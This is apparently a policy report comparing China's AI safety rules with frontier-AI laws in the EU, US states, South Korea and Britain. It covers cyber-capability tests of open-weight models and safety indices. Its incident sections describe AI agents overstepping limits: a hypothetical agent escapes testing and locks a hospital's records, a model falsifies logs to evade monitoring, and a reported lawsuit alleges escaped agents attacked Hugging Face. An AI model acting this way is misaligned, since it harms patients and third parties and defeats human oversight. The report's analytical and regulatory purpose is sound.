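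Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in his speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, but analysts disagree about whether this commits China to open-weight models. Alex Colville, who writes ASPI's newsletter, doubts that it does. He traces the slogan to the 2017 national AI plan and argues that it covers the sharing of research and technology in general, which leaves room to withhold the most powerful models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi turned next to risk awareness and control, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Kristy Loke, another contributor to Asia Society, sees openness as a long-term commitment. She expects officials to prohibit clear misuse and explore testing before release, and considers a blanket ban unlikely.

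On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to state television, describes how the proposal would work:

- Companies could not export models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data, and would need a licence for models trained on the next class.
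- The numerical markers for controlled models include training that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability among the world's top ten.
- Open-source releases would get an automatic licence, more or less as soon as the company applied.
- Letting foreigners use a model through an app or an online connection would not count as an export.

According to the same commentary, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had already registered under a temporary procedure and gone on to publish. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, concludes that Beijing is not blocking open models now but is showing that it can. Concordia AI also wrote that the proposal did not mean the end of open weights.

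For public safety, the proposal would mainly give officials advance notice. Kimi K3 exceeds the 2 trillion parameter mark, so Moonshot might have to register a successor of the same size before publishing it. But according to the commentary, the main concerns are data security, sensitive uses such as defence, and computing hardware. None of the criteria it lists covers whether a model could help someone shut down a hospital or make a pathogen, and an automatic licence would leave officials little time to check. Under these rules, Z.ai could have published GLM-5.3 without its two-week wait.

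### Tests of hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how close Chinese open-weight models are to the most advanced models at hacking. In July 2026 it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. The tasks included finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

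UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before its release, and that V4-Pro matched one from five months before. The gap was longer, about seven months, in simulated attacks on whole networks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, with mixed results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises, one of which required models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the most capable open-weight model in this field when it was released. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any program it chose on the target, which was the most serious outcome.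 The leading models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

In the other exercise, models attacked a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is a fair guide only to poorly protected systems. The institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

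Across these and other tests, the safeguards on leading Chinese models often failed to stop them from helping with cyberattacks. A gap of four to seven months also leaves little time to prepare. If the pattern holds, a hacking ability that only a few closed models have in January could appear by summer in a model that anyone can download.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Summer 2026 index grades nine developers on their safety practices. Seven outside reviewers judged them on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the Chinese companies with Anthropic, which received the highest overall grade.

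| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |

All three Chinese companies got their best or joint-best grade for current harms, which include watermarks, privacy and scores on standard safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better there than Meta, which received a D-. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. One would expect this pattern if regulation shaped their conduct, because Chinese rules on labels, personal data and content are detailed, while no binding rule plainly requires a developer to test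 whether its model can help make a weapon.

Other explanations are possible. The reviewers relied mostly on public material, so a company that tests in private can look the same as one that doesn't test at all. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, which may affect what it chooses to measure.

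Companies outside China also received low grades. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral failed overall, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety. Since the previous edition, DeepSeek has fallen from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba Cloud has stayed at D-. Evidence collection ended two months before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, so the next edition will be a better guide to whether that delay was part of a wider change.

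### Concordia AI's risk monitor and CAICT's tests

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere, and gives the models a risk index in each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the platform's first results from 2025, reports that the highest index recorded had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

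The risk index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, although they were among the most capable. Highly capable models therefore don't have to have a high index, and good safeguards presumably account for much of the difference. The index for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models peaked early and then declined, which suggests that Chinese developers can reduce these risks when they work on them.

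Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of 2026, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than a month earlier, so the August results are comparable with the older ones only if it scored both in the same way. The indices measure how dangerous models are in tests, not how many people have been harmed.

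Concordia AI runs the platform and also writes *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter that reports the platform's results and one of the main English sources on Chinese AI policy. The newsletter's reports are therefore not independent confirmation of the measurements, though that is no reason to dismiss them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute, tested 15 open coding models in 2025 for faulty code and for misuse such as writing malware. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to *ChinAI #351*. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, *AI Safety in China #24* reports. It published the results, but the ratings have no legal consequence of their own, so the developers of the two high-risk models could keep offering them.

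In February 2026 CAICT extended its general safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as *AI Safety in China #26* describes. If regulators asked for these results during filing, the benchmark would cover some of the risks that the content tests miss.

### How serious is China about AI safety?

Some close observers of Chinese AI policy believe that China's safety work is becoming more substantive, while others believe that its enforcement serves mainly to control information.

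Paul Triolo, who also reported from the Shanghai conference for Asia Society, argues that foreigners spent too long looking for a single Chinese counterpart to the UK institute. He says China is building a network of laboratories, standards bodies and university institutes that share the work. The network includes the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

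Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable member. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, which offers hundreds of tests for models from many developers. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's safety institute has developed a benchmark that includes catastrophic risks.

Officials' statements have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced US models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He treated AI-driven cyberattacks as a practical threat, though a minister has obvious reasons to stress American dangers. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models.

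This view explains why CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark and why TC260 keeps expanding its warnings, but not why so little of the research leads to enforcement. Triolo himself finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect approval. China could therefore keep publishing good safety research without any company having to withhold a dangerous model. The laboratory also develops its own models, so if it had these powers, it would be judging its competitors.

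Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes information control as a core design requirement of Chinese AI, since developers must keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter their models' output. *China Chatbot 26*, a 2025 newsletter from the China Media Project, finds that the Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests for models. Colville adds that the companion measures ban leading minors into "unsafe behaviours", a term that in Chinese regulatory usage could extend to support for independent journalism.

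People close to the regulators told Graylin that safety in practice means security and information control. CAICT's own comparison of safety tests supports this, finding that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

Information control explains the filing tests and the lack of any known penalty over danger to life well, but it is a weaker explanation for the ban on chatbots that encourage suicide or a state institute's interest in malware. A company worried only about political content also would not have delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking capabilities. Wang writes about freedom of expression and the export of Chinese models, so she does not consider the work on catastrophic risk.

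Part of the disagreement arises because people relied on different sources. Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference, but Graylin's conclusions draw on company heads and contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo's draw mainly on research institutes. Both can be right about the people they met. On the evidence up to early December 2026, Triolo's view better describes Chinese research and guidance, while Wang's better describes enforcement.

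Triolo's view would gain support if the CAC refused a filing because a model could help someone make a weapon, or if an ethics panel rejected a project as physically dangerous. MIIT's pilot may already have led to such a rejection, but outsiders will know only if the ministry publishes the results.

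## Binding AI safety laws in other jurisdictions compared with China's measures

The EU, California and South Korea have binding laws on the risks of the most powerful AI models, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. China has guidance on AI safety, but no binding rule that plainly covers the same ground. It does have binding requirements for public chatbots. A company in Shanghai must complete a filing before it opens a chatbot to the public, while a company in California can do so without anyone's permission.

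The laws also cover different companies. China requires filing for services that are open to the public and can influence public opinion, however small the model. Most foreign rules on frontier models apply according to how many calculations were used to train the model, and some also consider the developer's revenue. The threshold is usually 10²⁶ calculations in the United States and South Korea, and 10²⁵ in the EU.

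The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law | What it covers | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Ten uses of AI, whoever supplies or uses it | In force: eight since February 2025, two since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | General-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ calculations | In force: duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
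| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI in listed fields, such as power supply, hiring and medical devices | Still to come: December 2027 and August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Still to come: 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
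| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds | Still to come: 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Higher for repeat violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety duties above 10²⁶, if the model meets other criteria too | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year | 30 million won (about $20,300) |

### The European Union

The AI Act of 2024 applies to companies anywhere that put AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. A Chinese developer that sells a model in Europe therefore has to comply with both the Act and the CAC's rules.

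Article 5 of the Act lists the banned practices. The original eight include manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet. The two new bans cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

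None of the ten bans in Article 5 is a general ban on endangering public safety like the one in the Ethical Norms. The ban on harmful manipulation is similar to China's ban on companion services that manipulate users against their own interests. Someone who asked a chatbot for a poison would break ordinary criminal law in Europe, as in China, but would not violate Article 5.

The Act deals with the most serious dangers through its rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk includes large-scale harm to public health, safety and public security, so it overlaps with the Chinese concept of public safety. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities powerful enough to create this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that level as having systemic risk.

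Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model against theft; and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. China's filing standard does not require tests for any of the first three.

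The code has much the same legal status as China's recommended standard on generative AI. A company can refuse to sign the code, but must then prove compliance in another way. The two documents differ in the risks they cover.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, so there have been only a few months in which to judge how well the system works.

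According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later. It postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for AI used in listed fields and by 12 months for AI built into products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says it is misleading to describe the AI Act as simply delayed, because the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added the two bans. The amendment also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

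The delay matters for physical safety. The high-risk list includes AI systems that help run a city's power grid safely, but until 2 December 2027 their makers do not have to manage risks, keep logs, let humans oversee the systems or show before sale that they meet the rules. In China, a highly autonomous system for the same grid already needs an ethics review and a second review by outside experts. China's formal requirements for this kind of system took effect earlier, but the review rules carry no fines of their own.

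### California

SB 53 is the first of the three American state laws to take effect, and the other two follow it closely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

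- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This is much more precise and much narrower than "endangering public safety". It could cover a chatbot that helped a user poison a crowded station, but not one that helped the user poison a relative, or a robot arm that injured a worker. The law also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer could defend a chatbot's poison recipe by showing that a chemistry book contains a similar one.

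A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased models. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

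The law does not set the thresholds. A developer could decide that only a model able to design a new pathogen from start to finish is too dangerous, and release one that helps with half the steps. That release would not break the law if the developer's framework allowed it. The developer's main legal risk is breaking its own promises, because the law requires it to comply with the framework it publishes and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

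On the three-part test of legal force, California scores high on obligation but leaves much of the precision to the companies. In Chinese filing, by contrast, the standard sets the risks and the pass rate, and the provider has little say in what counts as a good answer.

California goes further than China in regulating models that developers use only internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In China, a laboratory would not have to file anything with the CAC for a model designed to plan attacks on power stations if it used the model only internally. A large developer in California would have to report on such a model to the state,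 but only in a confidential summary that it wrote itself.

The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who handle safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections address a weakness also found in Chinese ethics review, where outsiders may learn of a dangerous project only if an insider speaks up.

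Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $200 million and a model above the threshold would break the law by hiding an incident, but it would not face a fine under that clause. To penalize the start-up, the state would have to rely on another law, as Chinese officials do with the Ethics Review Measures.

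### New York and Illinois

New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 after further negotiations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state.

New York's law sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If death or serious injury is imminent, the limit is 24 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

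The negotiations also weakened the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original proposal. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a proposal that went to committee in July, would restore outside checks. It would let developers choose their own verifier until 2029 and then require them to use a state-accredited one.

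The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is already law, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

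Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is fair, but the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on frameworks, not whether the model is safe. A developer that set a careless threshold in its framework and kept to it could pass the audit. Chinese expert panels are similarly limited because they review a committee's decision rather than the system itself.

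Illinois also has the rule closest to China's filing requirement. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners, but does not describe what the model can do. Developers do not have to pass a safety test to file it.

Illinois will punish repeat violations more heavily than first ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A federal law could displace much of this state legislation, and California's act, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

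### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines support for the industry with basic duties on safety and transparency. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to deal with these duties before they enter the market.

The Act has separate rules for "high-performance" and "high-impact" AI. High-performance AI is the Korean equivalent of a frontier model. Its operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report these measures to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). High-impact AI is defined by where it is used, such as in healthcare or energy. Its operators must have a way for humans to intervene, a plan to protect users and records of their safety work. They must also "make efforts" to assess its effects on people's rights.

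Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the frontier-model safety rules. The law has the same numerical threshold for training computation as California's, but it also has other criteria, which explains how it could cover no existing model. This may change as developers train larger models.

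The Korean law also has the lightest enforcement of any law in the table. The ministry first orders a company to correct a violation and can fine it only if it ignores the order. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the grace period of at least a year covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. Korea's statute has a higher legal rank than any Chinese rule on generative AI, but Chinese regulators currently have much more power over chatbots.

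### The laws function by function

The next table sets the binding rules side by side. The Chinese column also includes ethics review, which is semi-binding.

| Function | China | EU | US states | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Listed content and conduct on public AI services | Ten practices, such as harmful manipulation | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk; breaking one's own framework | No list of banned AI uses |
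| Who must assess risk | Providers before filing; developers of ethically risky projects | Providers of models with systemic risk; later, makers of high-risk systems | Large frontier developers, by their own thresholds | Operators of high-performance AI |
| Who must learn of an incident, and how fast | Usually the provincial cyberspace office, in 4 hours | AI Office and national authorities, "without undue delay" | California: emergency office, in 15 days. New York and Illinois: state authorities, in 72 hours | No deadline for single incidents in the AI Basic Act |
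| Who checks | CAC at filing; company ethics committees; expert panels for listed work | AI Office | State officials, mainly from documents; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Science ministry |
| Largest penalty | 10 million yuan for network and content duties; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for personal data | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York | 30 million won |
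| Who can stop a system | CAC, for public services | Commission, for general-purpose models | No official has an express power in SB 53 to halt a model; a court might under other laws | Ministry can order a company to correct a violation |

China regulates public AI services more strictly before release than any American state does. A Chinese provider has to test its model, submit the results and wait before launching the service. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its own assessment, which it may do on the day it releases the model. The law gives no official the power to delay the launch, even if the assessment shows a serious danger.

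Ranking the laws by fines alone would give a different order. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a 3% fine in the EU would be $300 million. China's maximum is 10 million yuan (about $1.49 million), California's is $1 million, and Korea's is roughly $20,000.

However, the Chinese regulator has more power than its fines suggest. If that company earned all its revenue from one chatbot, a month's suspension would cost it more than $800 million. The CAC can keep a product off the market, so it seldom needs a large fine. The penalties it imposed over labelling in April 2026 were warnings and orders to correct the problem, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

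The ranking changes again when the laws are compared by which dangers a developer must look for. The EU and the three states name weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, either in the law itself or in a code that supports it. China's binding tests are mostly about content, and its best descriptions of those three dangers are in the non-binding Safety Framework. China has no binding test for whether a chatbot helps make a pathogen, though its officials can stop a chatbot. Officials in California can read about such a test but cannot stop the release.

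### One incident under four laws

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and sells a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The company is testing an agent built on that model, and at 08:00 on a Monday the agent escapes the test environment. It enters a hospital's network and locks the staff out of patient records for nine hours. A nurse working without the records gives one patient the wrong dose, and the patient spends a week in intensive care. The hospital loses 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million), which is enough for the incident to count as at least "relatively major" under the CAC's thresholds.

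The table shows what would follow if the company and the hospital were both in the place named.

| Place | First day | Within 15 days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Report to the provincial cyberspace office within 4 hours, and to the police within 24 | Explain the cause within 72 hours of the first report | Submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident; repeat the ethics review if the risk has changed greatly |
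| EU | Developer must report "without undue delay", with no limit in hours | First report within 5 days for a serious cyberattack, under the voluntary code | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California | Tell the police or a safety agency within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | Follow the company's own framework; send the state summaries of any new assessments of internal risk |
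| South Korea | No deadline in the AI Basic Act | No deadline in the AI Basic Act | Report on risk management if the model counts as high-performance; obey any corrective order |

China clearly has the shortest reporting deadline, but it is less clear who has to report. The four-hour limit applies most obviously to the hospital, because its network failed, and the limit drops to one hour if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. The company should probably report as well, because its own test environment also failed. The rules are harder to apply when one organisation's software attacks another's network.

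The table also slightly favors China, because the Chinese deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules and the others from AI laws. Under the EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, the hospital would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. South Korea's network law gives online service providers 24 hours to report an intrusion into their own systems. Those duties fall mainly on the victim, who may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

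If the patient had not been injured, the Chinese deadlines would stay the same, because the hospital's losses already meet the threshold. California would probably not require a report, because SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

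The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life, but a loss of control counts as one only after somebody is hurt. The company could argue that it did not yet have to warn anyone while the hospital's records were down and every patient was in danger. Illinois copied these definitions, so its shorter deadline would not help.

A model that deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company might have to report the agent's escape if the agent had falsified its logs to get out, but would not have to if it had simply found an open internet connection.

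An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, which legislators later amended, treated a frontier model acting autonomously as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That approach suits near misses better because whether an event counts depends on what it shows about future risk.

If the company had not yet released the model, California's duties would still apply because they cover internal use, and China's cybersecurity rules would also still apply. The EU's position would become uncertain. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but it does not exclude tests in real-world conditions. The company would say that it had run the test in a closed environment, and the Commission could reply that testing in a hospital counts as testing in real-world conditions.

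### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

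The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance. Both are much older than SB 53, and neither requires a death or an injury. This matters because the known damage was to computer systems and data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000. Another way of counting, for example by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger figure. The state also seeks any profits from the violations.

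A court order could matter more than the money because a judge could end up deciding how OpenAI must contain its agents, a power SB 53 gives no official. California has asked the court to make the company stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. The court has not yet ruled on California's claims.

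The lawsuit resembles the Chinese practice of borrowing penalties from other statutes. In both places, officials facing a new danger turned to general laws because the AI safety rule was too narrow or had no suitable penalty. But California has publicly used such laws against a developer over agents that escaped a test, and no similar Chinese case is known.

### Voluntary measures in the United States and Britain

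The US federal government has no binding safety law for frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which encourages but does not require developers to share certain new models with the government for security assessments up to 30 days before wider release. Mills writes that the order also sets up a clearing house to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

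US federal AI safety measures have far less legal force than China's, but the two governments check for different things. Chinese filing is compulsory and mostly concerns what a chatbot writes, whereas US government testers have measured whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. If the company agrees to take part, a voluntary test for a dangerous ability can reveal more about that ability than a compulsory check that doesn't cover it.

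Britain also relies on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models but is not a regulator. A minister defended this approach in a debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister pointed out that existing rules apply to AI where people use it and that the government has taken powers over illegal content from chatbots.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, concludes that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It finds voluntary cooperation inadequate because such cooperation does not guarantee that the institute can see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the government and the company disagree about a danger.

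The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's powers. Its list is also a useful way to examine China:

| Gap in Britain | China's position |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Risk grades, but only in guidance |
| Legal power to get access to models | Yes for public services: providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their data and algorithms |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Partly: outside experts review listed research, but providers may test their own chatbots |
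| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Weak: ethics review, mostly by the company's own committee |
| Safety evidence before release | Yes for public services, mostly about content |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Yes for cybersecurity incidents; near misses probably fall outside it |
| Power to restrict or halt a system | Yes for public services |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Proposed export licences for some open models, with no test of dangerous abilities |
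| Liability and redress | Courts apply ordinary fault and product liability rules |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Anyone can report an ethics violation, but this is narrower than California's protection |

China has binding powers in four of the areas where the committee found Britain lacking: access, evidence before release, incident reporting and stopping a system. Except for incident reporting, these powers apply only to services open to the public. The two countries look more alike on models inside the laboratory, where officials rely largely on what developers choose to tell them.

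The committee wants a combination of laws, including a duty on developers to prevent harm and criminal penalties for misusing models. It also recognises that any national law has limits, since American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Even with a power to halt deployment, Britain could not retrieve the copies of an open-weight model.

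## The arguments for and against a binding AI safety law in China

Chinese officials have repeatedly promised a comprehensive AI law. They have not said whether it will cover models kept inside a laboratory or models whose weights anyone can download. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs such a law yet, and those who want one have written quite different drafts.

### What the government has promised

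The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster study of AI legislation, Caixin reports. In its plan for the year, published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. But the NPC Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, left research and drafting to "relevant parties" and scheduled no reading of a bill, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

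The NDRC, the planning agency, gave the fullest statement on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, set out the government's plans for the five-year period to 2030. As Beijing Daily's *加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法，明确合规边界* (2026) reports, the government will:

- speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, as the main structure of a wider body of AI law
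- speed up laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI
- establish safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI
- review regularly how the rules work, and change those that no longer fit
- allow transition periods, and support "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under supervision
- encourage developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative

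Wang gave no date for a draft and mentioned no penalties for breaking the law. Wang also did not specify which developers it would cover, whether by computing power, revenue or type of service.

The "whole life cycle" of AI would include training, which the filing rules leave out, but Wang used the phrase for standards and ethical guidelines, which may be voluntary. The promise about incident reports uses the verb *tuidong* (推动), which means to push or promote, so it does not commit the government to making reporting compulsory, though a law could still do so.

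### The case for a binding law

The argument has four premises:

- Competition weakens companies' voluntary restraint.
- Some harms from AI cannot be undone.
- China's binding duties fall mainly on services for the public, and largely spare research and open-weight releases.
- Only a statute can reach the most dangerous work.

Guangming Daily's *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (2026) argues that governments can no longer rely on companies to regulate themselves and fix problems afterwards, partly because leading companies have a commercial interest in their own tests. It cites Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, who pointed out that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking ability also advertised the model.

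Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the best Chinese counterexample, but nothing obliged its competitors to do the same. A law could make every Chinese developer wait, so careful developers would not lose ground to less careful ones. But it would not bind American developers, and a Chinese company that had to wait might lose customers abroad. Competition is therefore as much a reason for an international agreement as for a national law.

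Open-weight models pose the clearest risk of irreversible harm. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) reports that the three leading Chinese models of summer 2026, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, all have public weights. It also reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 points on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of the closed models GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. If a successor with public weights proved able to shut down hospitals, no regulator could recall the copies already downloaded.

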